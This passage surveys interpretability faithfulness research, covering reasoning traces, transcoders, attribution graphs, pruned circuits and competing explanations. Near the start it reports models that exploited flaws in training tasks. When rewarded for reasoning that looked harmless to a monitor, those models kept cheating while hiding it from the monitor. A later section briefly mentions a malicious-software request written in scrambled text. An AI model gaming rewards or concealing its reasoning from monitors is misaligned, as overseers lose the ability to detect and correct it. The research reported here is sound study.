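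Barez and colleagues accept that written steps can be necessary and want researchers to judge faithfulness task by task. They also warn that a model can depend on the text even when its meaning doesn't matter. Some models solve more problems when they write meaningless filler such as rows of dots, apparently because the extra tokens allow more computation. Others do about as well after training on corrupted reasoning as they do after training on correct reasoning.

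An incomplete account can also be enough for monitoring. A supervisor who reads an agent's reasoning for signs of cheating doesn't need to know every cause of its behaviour, and a written plan to cheat is a good reason to investigate. Bowen Baker and colleagues caught models exploiting flaws in their training tasks by monitoring their reasoning. When they also rewarded models for reasoning that looked harmless to the monitor, the models learned to produce it while still cheating. Clean reasoning is therefore much weaker evidence of honesty than a written plan is of cheating, especially if developers have trained the model to produce clean reasoning.

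## Can a simplified circuit give the right output by the wrong steps?

A language model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, so researchers also try to trace the computation directly. They look for circuits, which are sets of internal parts whose interactions account for some behaviour. In large language models, they often trace these interactions through a simplified copy of the network. If the copy reaches the network's output by different steps, the circuit describes a mechanism the network doesn't have.

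### Replacing layers with readable features

A transformer's MLP layers, which process each word separately, are a major obstacle to tracing circuits. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) reports that a readable feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Tracing such a feature through the layer can therefore produce a circuit far too large to read.

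A transcoder replaces the layer. It converts the layer's input into a few active features and uses them to predict the layer's output. A sparse autoencoder only reconstructs the activations it is given.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer l is

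ŷ(l) = Σ W(k→l) a(k)

where the sum runs over all layers k up to l, a(k) lists the activations of the features at layer k, and W(k→l) holds the weights with which they write to layer l. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ(l) and the real output, summed over all layers. It also reduces a sparsity penalty, which grows as more features become active.

### A copy that matches on one prompt

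Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues built one for an 18-layer research model, using 10 million features. The replacement model's most likely next word matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. They left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80 percent confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure. Errors also build up through the replacement model because errors in earlier layers distort the input to later ones.

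To study a single prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model. They record the difference between each layer's real output and the transcoder's prediction, and add it back as a correction. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how strongly each word draws on earlier ones, at their values for that prompt. The local model's output then matches the original's exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this match holds only for that prompt, because the corrections are specific to it.

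For example, suppose a layer outputs 7 on one prompt and the transcoder predicts 5. Adding a correction of 2 makes the match exact, but a correction of 7 would have done the same if the transcoder had predicted 0. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the transcoder works like the layer. On another prompt, the layer outputs 10 and the transcoder predicts 4, so adding the same correction of 2 gives only 6.

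An attribution graph shows the local replacement model as nodes and arrows. The nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the possible next words and the corrections, called error nodes. An arrow's strength is the activation of the feature it starts from, multiplied by a weight. If a feature has an activation of 3 and the weight is 0.5, the arrow adds 1.5 to the input of the feature it points to. The total of all incoming arrows determines whether that feature becomes active.

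Ameisen and colleagues gave the research model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote the letters D, A and G in the right positions. These activate features that promote the output "DAG".

The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so a pruning algorithm ranks the nodes by their total influence on the output and keeps those that account for about 80 percent of that influence. This typically removes nine in ten nodes. The researchers then group similar features by hand, which makes the graph readable but adds another layer of interpretation.

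### What the scores measure

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence passes through features instead of error nodes. Suppose the output gets 80 percent of its input from feature F and 20 percent from an error node, and F gets 75 percent from the prompt's words and 25 percent from another error node.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's words rather than at error nodes. Here it is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. The output has a weight of 1 and F a weight of 0.8, so the score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 1.8, or about 0.78.

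In a representative example from Ameisen and colleagues, a graph made with a cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.37 and 0.78. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores of 0.617 and 0.902 for a newer cross-layer transcoder on the language model Qwen3-8B.

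Pruning lowers the scores because the influence of every removed node counts as error. For another acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, and a version with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

A high score doesn't show that the features work the way the network does. Zhuo and colleagues compared four cross-layer transcoders, and the one that reconstructed the layers worst had the second-best replacement score. They attribute this to its larger number of active features, which created more paths for influence to flow through. A transcoder that reconstructed every layer perfectly would need no error nodes and would score 1 on both measures, even if its steps differed from the network's.

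### Gaps that the graph does and doesn't mark

Error nodes at least show the reader where the explanation stops. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model that refused a request for malicious software. The request was written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, and almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

Freezing attention leaves a gap that the graph doesn't mark. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, it picked option B, 1945. The graph traces the answer to a feature that is active on the text after "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. That apparently happens when attention selects the right option, and the graph treats this selection as given. A reader could therefore mistake the graph for an explanation of how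 the model recalls dates.

The graphs also show only active features, although an inactive one may be crucial. Claude has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. If the model invents a fact about an unfamiliar person, this may be because the "can't answer" features were wrongly inactive. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, but a graph of a single prompt would omit them when they are inactive.

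Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by changing features in the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that such tests are partly independent of the transcoder. In the test that swapped Texas for California, for example, the answer Sacramento came from the original model. A transcoder that misrepresented the model would tend to predict effects that don't appear.

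The tests give weaker evidence for the individual arrows. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that, with attention frozen, a feature's direct effect on the next feature follows almost automatically from the weights. If a graph shows A activating B and B activating C, suppressing A will weaken B almost by construction, so it is more informative to check whether C weakens too. Ameisen and colleagues also usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layer where the effect was largest.

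A broader test compared the effects of making the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the two models had changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The differences grew considerably over later layers, so the graphs are better evidence for short chains of causes than for long ones.

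### One repeated example

A transcoder can reconstruct its training data well and still compute the result differently from the layer it imitates. In an informal note called *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), this happens in a network that only removes minus signs. For each number x in its input, the network computes

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

so −3 becomes 0 + 3 = 3. Most of the numbers in the training data are zero. Trained on such data, a transcoder finds the same two features for each number.

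Olah then repeated one input in the training data, a list that starts with 1, 1, 1 and continues with zeros. When this list made up 5 percent of the data, the transcoder developed a feature that responded to it and produced the whole answer at once. The original network does not treat this list differently from other inputs.

A simple version with three inputs x1, x2 and x3, all zero or positive, shows what can go wrong. One feature computes ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) and adds the result to all three outputs. Three other features each handle one input but stay off for the repeated example. The first computes ReLU(x1 − x2 − x3) and adds it only to the first output, and the other two do the same for x2 and x3.

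| Input | Original output | Transcoder output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

If inputs like the one in the last row are rare, the mistake hardly affects the average error. But someone who studied the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the network had memorised a particular list.

The sparsity penalty favours the memorised solution because it needs only one active feature for (1, 1, 1), while the faithful solution needs three. If the example makes up a share r of the data and each active feature adds s to the penalty, memorising the example lowers the average penalty by 2rs. Doubling the repetition therefore has the same effect as doubling s. This fits Olah's finding that the product of repetition and sparsity pressure controls whether such features form.

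Olah's proposed remedy compares the Jacobians of the network and the transcoder. A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which each output changes when each input changes slightly. At (1, 1, 1), raising x1 in the original affects only the first output. In the transcoder it affects all three, because they all depend on the same sum. The two Jacobians are

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
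| Original, output 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Original, output 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Transcoder, every output | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The outputs are identical, but six of the nine rates are wrong. If training adds the squared differences to the loss as a penalty, this solution's loss rises by 6. In Olah's experiment, such a penalty removed the memorised feature, but the features for the three numbers remained slightly distorted.

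The remedy may be harder to apply to real networks. A transcoder could imitate the right rates with features that barely contribute to the output. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable, because real neurons serve several purposes at once and some of the rates reflect purposes irrelevant to the current input. He describes the note as preliminary and asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

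*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) has since compared Jacobians in real language models. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's was only about 0.3, compared with 0.58 between the two tables above. Nearly all of the match came from features that closely copied single neurons. The remaining features reached only about 0.05 on their own.

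They also built a simpler replacement model that keeps only the most active neurons and adjusts their combined output with a trained linear step. It reconstructed the layers less accurately than the transcoders did but matched the original model's predictions more closely, so some of what transcoders reconstruct seems to matter little for the model's behaviour. The Jacobian comparison covers only very small changes, and Olah's point about imperfect matches applies too. A similarity of 0.3 is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't measure how many of the transcoder's features are wrong.

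### Two steps become one

Cross-layer transcoders can also skip a step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) shows this with a small network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ.

The researchers set the network's weights by hand, so they knew its mechanism. Its first layer computes

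e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1; otherwise e and f are both 0. g and h depend on c and d in the same way. The second layer computes i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d. For the input (1, −1, −1, 1), for example, e and h are 1, so i = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

With enough sparsity pressure, a cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Instead, eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and wrote the results of both layers directly. The other four activated when one of the pairs was equal, and they cancelled the corresponding results.

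The transcoder correctly shows which inputs make the expression true, but it misleads someone who asks whether the network works out the two XORs before combining them. If we intervene by setting e to 0 for the input (1, −1, −1, 1), the second layer of the original network computes 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the answer changes to false. The transcoder's answer remains true because it comes straight from the input.

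When the researchers trained a separate transcoder for each layer, the second transcoder did read e, f, g and h. The network also passes on a, b, c and d, so the transcoder could have read those too, but training gave those inputs no weight.

The shortcut adds little to the sparsity penalty because the penalty depends mainly on how many features are active. Once a feature is active in the first layer, letting it write to later layers increases the penalty only slightly. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty depends on the combined length of all the weights a feature writes with. The lengths for different layers combine like those of perpendicular arrows, so one feature that writes to ten layers with weights of length 1 in each counts as √10, or about 3.2, while ten separate features that each write to one layer would count as 10.

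The researchers suggest adding up the lengths for each layer separately, which would remove this discount. Someone who tried a similar penalty on transcoders for Qwen 3 saw little change in how features were distributed across the layers. Alternatively, letting features write only to the next few layers would rule out the longest shortcuts, but a feature could still skip a step within its range.

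### Does this happen in language models?

In real language models, the researchers had no known mechanism to compare against, so their evidence is indirect. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Separate transcoders, trained under otherwise similar conditions, had roughly equal numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2, nearly all the direct influence on the output came from the first two layers in the cross-layer transcoder's graphs, but it was spread over all layers in the graphs from separate transcoders.

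Zhuo and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern in Qwen3-8B. Layer 3 received 13.8 active features per word, even though the early layers are easy to reconstruct, while the last layer received only 0.9. But the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, also received many features, so the transcoder had apparently not moved most of the computation to the start.

The two kinds of transcoder can also give different explanations of the same output. Gemma 2 has memorised the MIT software licence, and after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" it predicts "sell". In the graph from the cross-layer transcoder, the answer depends mostly on features that identify individual words, which suggests pure memorisation. In the graph from separate transcoders, a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs also contributes.

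The researchers found no counterpart to this verb feature in the cross-layer transcoder. Yet the feature became active on 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and on none of 20 texts without them. Setting it to a negative value made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. This is good evidence that the model can use such a feature, but not that the feature plays the role shown in the graph. The researchers accept that the cross-layer transcoder may give the correct account of the licence, and that the separate transcoders may show an intermediate step the model doesn't take.

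Shabalin and Piotrowski also report what they call preliminary evidence, from two openly available cross-layer transcoders, that connections across layers may be less faithful. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, and features unlike neurons matched the Jacobian poorly in their other tests.

When the researchers first published the XOR example, a reader objected that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, and proposed testing the transcoders on inputs other than 1 and −1. The researchers welcomed the test but replied that two systems can agree on every input and still work differently. For example, one program might multiply whole numbers by repeated addition and another by the method taught at school.

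The objection is reasonable if the reader only wants to predict outputs, but it fails if the reader wants to change the network. An engineer who tries to disable repeated addition in the second program will find none there, even though the two programs always give the same answer.

### Merging repeated steps and losing real ones

Ameisen and colleagues chose cross-layer transcoders partly because networks often represent the same thing in several layers. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", their research model had to produce "Denmark". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a chain of seven steps, all of them features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. For a prompt about capitals, using the cross-layer transcoder shortened the graph's average path from prompt to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

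The repetition may keep information from fading. In many networks, activations grow larger from layer to layer, so an early contribution becomes relatively small unless later layers strengthen it. Merging the repeated steps does little harm if the reader wants to know which information led to "Denmark".

The same graph also shows how merging can go too far. With separate transcoders, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the city and country features then reinforce one another. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. If it also happens in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder has left it out along with the repetition.

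One way to test whether a layer depends on an earlier one is to interrupt the connection between them in the original network. In the XOR network, the second layer needs the intermediate results e, f, g and h, so the network can't compute the answer without that connection. If two layers independently add to the same feature, the second can still add its contribution without the first.

This test is less clear when each layer strengthens what it receives. Suppose one layer writes 1 unit of "Copenhagen" and each of the next two doubles the total, which gives 4. Interrupting the chain reduces the total, even though no later layer has computed anything new. Researchers should therefore also check whether the later layers take a new step, such as going from "Copenhagen" to "Denmark", or only repeat "Copenhagen" more strongly.

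### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Other simplifications besides trained transcoders can also match a network on familiar data and fail elsewhere. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to complete sequences of brackets. After "([", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "]". The task had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten levels deep in the training sequences.

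The researchers then simplified the numbers that the second layer's attention uses to find the matching bracket, keeping only the directions along which these numbers varied most in training examples. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original on nearly all sequences with familiar patterns of opening and closing. On unfamiliar patterns, the original remained almost perfect but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so someone who relied on the simplification would have underestimated the network.

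The four dimensions apparently captured coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's nesting level was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions. The coarse facts are often enough for simple sequences, but the network needs the finer distinctions for harder ones. The simplification drops these distinctions because they account for little of the variation in the training examples.

Another simplification erred in the opposite direction and would have made the network look more reliable than it was. Attention normally draws on several earlier positions at once, but Friedman and colleagues forced it to use only the highest-scoring one. The simplified model closely matched the original on unfamiliar patterns. On brackets nested more deeply than in training, it was slightly more accurate than the original, which was right about 75 percent of the time. A simplification that matches the network on one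 kind of new input may therefore not match it on another.

The researchers found similar gaps in larger models trained to predict the next character in Java code. When they simplified one attention component at a time, the simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one component reduced agreement on such names to 75 percent in Java and as little as 61 percent in the other languages. That component seems to copy earlier text, which requires finding an exact position. Deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap, possibly because human-written code offers other clues to the right bracket.

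### Pruning that creates a new mechanism

In 2025, Gao and colleagues proposed training transformers with mostly zero weights to make their circuits easier to find. A pruning algorithm then removes as many internal nodes as possible while maintaining high performance on a narrow task. A later replication confirmed that these networks usually have smaller circuits than ordinary networks and that the circuits look readable, but it found that pruning can produce a circuit for something the network doesn't do.

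One task was to continue a sentence such as "when Rita went home," with "she" if the name was a woman's and "he" if it was a man's. The replication then changed the correct answers to "when" for a woman's name and "is" for a man's. The network had no reason to learn this rule, but pruning still found a circuit that followed it with more than 95 percent accuracy. That circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the original task.

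Pruning can make a circuit give the right output by the wrong steps if it removes nodes that normally cancel others. Suppose that, after a woman's name, one node adds 4 to the score of "when" and another subtracts 4, so together they have no effect. If the algorithm removes the second node, "when" gains 4 points and may become the circuit's answer, even though the full network cancels that gain.

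A circuit for a real task can also follow the wrong rule. In another test, the network completed sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", referring to the first person. The examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's.

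The original network was also right 81 percent of the time when both people had the same gender, so it could not have relied only on the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 produced circuits that did well on the mixed pairs, but many of these circuits got nearly every same-gender pair wrong. A reader could not have predicted this from their results on the mixed pairs. The same procedure with a different random start could also give a circuit that behaved quite differently on the same-gender pairs.

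Some nodes changed their meaning. One responded to women's names in the pruned circuit but to men's names in the original network. Another circuit had lost the attention pattern that the original network used to find the name. It still picked out the name, but did so by drawing equally on every word and relying on nodes that were active only on names.

Normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, may be part of the problem. After pruning, it can greatly amplify a weak signal that would have had little effect in the full network. Keeping the scale at its original value led to much larger circuits. These circuits handled same-gender pairs better in the larger of two networks but worse in the smaller one.

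Attribution graphs may be less vulnerable to this problem because their pruning algorithm ranks nodes by influence and doesn't search for a combination that produces the right answer. A direct test would be to look for graphs that predict the wrong behaviour on new prompts, as the circuits for the two names did.

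## What if several incompatible explanations fit equally well?

In the pronoun task, pruning produced conflicting circuits, and testing them on sentences about two people of the same gender showed which ones were wrong. Researchers don't always have such a test. Two explanations can describe different steps, yet match the network on every input and pass all the usual checks. A question is identifiable if the available evidence allows only one answer, and many questions about a network's mechanism may not be identifiable.

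### Two circuits for XOR

Consider a network that computes a XOR b, where each input is 1 for true or 0 for false. It has four units:

u = ReLU(a − b), v = ReLU(b − a), s = ReLU(a + b), t = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The network answers "true" if u + v + s − 2t is above 0.5.

| a, b | u + v | s − 2t | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | true |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | true |
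| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |

One explanation is that u and v check whether either input is larger than the other. Another is that s counts the true inputs and t cancels the count if there are two. To test a circuit, researchers usually switch off everything else and see whether the answers stay right, then check that no unit in the circuit can be removed without causing errors. Both pairs pass these tests and are the same size, so the results give no reason to prefer one pair, even though the two have no unit in common. Of the 16 possible sets of units, six give the right answer on every input.

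### How many explanations can one network have?

In 2025, Maxime Méloux and three co-authors studied this problem by training very small networks on logical functions, which let them list every candidate explanation and apply the field's own criteria to each. They started from circuits and looked for interpretations, and also started from algorithms and looked for places where a network might carry them out.

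*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists several circuits with zero error, several interpretations of each circuit and several algorithms that matched the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the network's size. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, many incompatible circuits remained even when researchers also required them to be minimal, and networks with random weights had explanations too. These results depend on the existing criteria for a valid explanation, and stricter criteria might leave fewer. An exhaustive search for explanations is also possible only in tiny networks.

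Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for competing circuits in GPT-2 on a task where the model must name the person who receives something. They searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with all others set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The model chose the right name every time with either set, though the sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1 percent of the distinct connections across both.

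This overlap is about twice what chance would produce, although Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. GPT-2 has about 32,500 such connections, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The circuits from 20 searches had only 11 connections in common, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. Those 11 were enough to get more than 90 percent of the names right, so the circuits may have had a small common core.

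Three of the 11 connections form a path from input to output that is 86.7 percent accurate by itself. Removing any one of them from the full model hardly changes its accuracy, but removing any two lowers it to about 31 percent. When the researchers banned all three, they could no longer find a good circuit for the whole task, but they could still find one for each of the two orders in which the names appear. The results support their claim that no single connection is indispensable, but give less support to the broader claim that there is no privileged mechanism.

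Chen and colleagues also argue that we should expect competing circuits in large networks. If a network's output is roughly a sum of many small contributions, different selections of them can add up to nearly the same total, just as 5 + 1 and 4 + 2 both make 6. The answer stays the same as long as the totals are close enough. The number of possible selections grows very quickly with the number of connections. However, a selection that works with everything else switched off may not be a mechanism the full network uses. Pruning can even find circuits for rules the network doesn't follow.

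Competing circuits would matter less if they all worked the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that circuits found with different inputs for the same task had different structures but were functionally interchangeable, in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable. Both results may be right, because the two studies varied different things.

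Choosing the circuit with the highest faithfulness score isn't reliable either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) constructs pairs of equally large circuits in which the one that scores higher on the standard faithfulness metric reproduces the model's behaviour less well.

Some competing explanations are compatible because they describe the network at different levels of abstraction. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on the chosen level, so a network always has more than one. "It compares the inputs" and a list of the weights of u and v can both be true. The problem arises when two explanations disagree at the same level, for example about which units the answer depends on.

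### Matching any algorithm to any network

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and test whether a network carries it out. They hypothesize that part of a layer's activations stores one of the algorithm's intermediate results, then replace that part with its value from a run on another input. The network's answer should then change as the algorithm predicts. The algorithm's score is the share of cases in which this happens.

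Researchers can also test parts of a network that aren't groups of neurons, by applying a reversible map to the activations, swapping part of the result and then reversing the map. This makes it easier to find information spread over many neurons, but the map itself can perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

For example, suppose a layer stores h = 2a + b, and later layers output "true" if h is 1 or 2. The table shows two ways to split h into a pair of numbers.

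| a, b | h | Map 1: (a XOR b, a) | Map 2: (b, a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 0 | 2 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 1 | 3 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

With map 1, swapping the first number always changes the answer as if the layer had already computed the XOR, and with map 2, as if the layer had only stored b for a later comparison. Both algorithms therefore get a perfect score, but the layer only encodes the two inputs, and map 1 itself does the comparison.

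Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general version of this result. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task perfectly matches any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
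- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the network's input can be identified from its activations, so a complicated enough map can compute the algorithm's intermediate results from them. In reverse, the map can take intermediate results and produce activations that make the later layers give the answer the algorithm predicts.

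The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that researchers could find it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps on language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, using the task with the two names. The algorithm they tested first determined the order of the names and then used it to choose the answer. With these maps, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size. Two of the models never learned the task even when fully trained. The theorem doesn't cover networks that fail at the task, so these results suggest that the maps learned to do it.

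The match failed on names that were not in the map's training data. Testing maps on new kinds of input can therefore expose some false matches. Another safeguard is to allow only linear maps. On the same task, linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's progress during training.

But restricting researchers to linear maps helps only if networks store the relevant information linearly. If they don't, a linear map may miss a real mechanism, and a more flexible one may produce a false match. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated the map should be. Hewitt and Liang faced the same problem earlier with probes powerful enough to learn a task by themselves.

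### A salmon in a brain scanner

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis identified brain areas whose activity appeared to predict the emotional situations. The researchers had deliberately run many tests without correcting for their number. If each of 1,000 tests has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, there will be about 50 false alarms.

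The paper repeats the demonstration with BERT, using random weights instead of trained ones. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, several patterns in the network's activations were correlated with whether the review was positive. These correlations were nominally significant, again without correcting for the number of tests. A probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance. The network had learned nothing about films or opinions, but even random layers preserve some information about which words a sentence contains.

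The paper separates four kinds of failure:

- Estimation error is when a result depends on chance, such as which sentences the researchers happened to use. The uncorrected correlations are an example.
- Misspecification is when even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. No single weighted sum of a and b can reproduce XOR, for example.
- Non-identifiability is when several incompatible explanations fit equally well, like the two pairs of units in the XOR network.
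- A mismatch between measurement and claim is when researchers measure one thing and report another. They might show that a probe can read a concept and then claim that the network uses it.

More data can reduce estimation error, but it doesn't help with non-identifiability. Both circuits would still fit the XOR network after a million tests on its four inputs. The paper describes this as the deepest of the four problems and traces it to two causes. Sometimes researchers allow so many kinds of explanation that several fit the same data, as with Sutter and colleagues' maps. In other cases, the network itself contains several paths that are each enough to produce the answer.

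### An explanation as an answer to chosen questions

The paper's proposal is to treat an explanation as a surrogate that researchers fit for a stated purpose. They have to specify three things: a set of questions about the network, with a weight μ(q) for each question q; a class of permitted surrogates; and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of a surrogate e is then

L(e) = Σ μ(q) · D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

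where the sum runs over all the questions. The best explanation is the permitted surrogate with the smallest error. If only one has this error, the question of how to explain the network is identifiable. The paper also allows researchers to treat some differences as irrelevant, such as rotating all the activations.

In the XOR network, the permitted surrogates are circuits, the 16 possible sets of the network's four units, and each answer is either right or wrong. One set of questions covers the network's answer to each of the four inputs. Another covers what the answer to each input would be if someone switched off one of the four units, which gives 16 questions. If a circuit leaves out a unit, it predicts that switching off that unit changes nothing. The table shows the six circuits that are right about all four inputs.

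| Units in the circuit | Wrong about normal operation (of 4) | Wrong about switching off a unit (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| u, v | 0 | 3 |
| s, t | 0 | 2 |
| u, v, t | 0 | 3 |
| u, s, t | 0 | 1 |
| v, s, t | 0 | 1 |
| u, v, s, t | 0 | 0 |

The circuit with u and v correctly predicts all of the network's answers, but it is less accurate for an engineer who wants to know what happens if u fails. If u fails on the input (1, 0), the circuit predicts that the answer will change to "false", but the network still answers "true" because of s. If all 20 questions count equally, the circuit's error rises from 0 to 3/20.

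Extra questions can rule out explanations that fit perfectly but can never add new ones, because an explanation that is right about all 20 questions is also right about the first four. Here the only explanation left is the whole network, so the engineer no longer has a simplified one.

Researchers can also get a unique answer by allowing fewer surrogates. If they limit themselves to circuits made of units that subtract one input from the other, the answer is u and v. The paper accepts such restrictions, including a preference for simple explanations, as long as researchers report them as assumptions, not findings.

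Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always break the tie. In the paper's example, a network copies its input to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. An explanation that uses only A is as simple as one that uses only B. Swapping the units' names leaves the network unchanged, so any preference that treats the two units alike can't choose between the explanations.

### What a null model can rule out

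A null model is a system known to lack the mechanism in question. If researchers get equally good results from a null model, those results are poor evidence that they have found the mechanism. Adebayo and colleagues used networks with random weights as null models to test saliency maps, and Heap and colleagues did the same to test feature labels.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. Researchers apply the same method to the real network and to B null models. If k of these score at least as well as the real network, the p-value is

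p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 null models does as well, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

Researchers tested probes on BERT by comparing them with probes on 100 randomized copies of the network. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing in every layer of the trained network, but the test could not distinguish them in any layer from probes on the randomized copies. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers.

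The test measures what the trained layers add, so failing it doesn't show that the information is absent. BERT's other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the word embeddings, and random layers can carry that information forward.

The right null model therefore depends on the claim. Another experiment trained probes to predict the coordinates of places from their names. It kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the layers after them. The probes explained about 45 percent of the variation in coordinates at the input and about 38 percent after the last random layer. Probes on the trained model's last layers did clearly better than those on the random ones. This supports the claim that the layers learned something about geography in training, but a large part of the apparent map of the world was already in the embeddings.

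Passing the test rules out only the null model that researchers used. If two explanations both pass, the test can't distinguish between them. Both circuits in the XOR network could pass easily, because a random network will rarely contain a pair of units that computes XOR.

### Will better interventions find the one true mechanism?

Some researchers hold that a network carries out one particular algorithm, and that several explanations fit only because the tests are too weak. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says its argument is compatible with this view. Anyone trying to find the true algorithm still needs evidence that rules out the alternatives.

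A series of blog posts tried to find such evidence in a tiny network trained on XOR. Two candidate circuits, numbered 34 and 44, matched the network on normal, noisy and unusual inputs. In *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, changing the activations of units inside the circuits only slightly favoured circuit 34. Extreme changes to units outside the circuits disrupted the match for both, so neither captured everything that could affect the network's answer.

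*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* then swapped activations between runs on different inputs. Several circuits got perfect scores on tests of whether they were sufficient and necessary for the answer. Applying the same tests to the rest of the network singled out circuit 34. But there are several ways to connect the units of circuit 34, and the best variants tied again.

These results partly support the realists, since better interventions did eliminate candidates. They also show that eliminating candidates is hard, even in a network small enough to check every circuit. In larger networks, some backup paths may matter only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal them.

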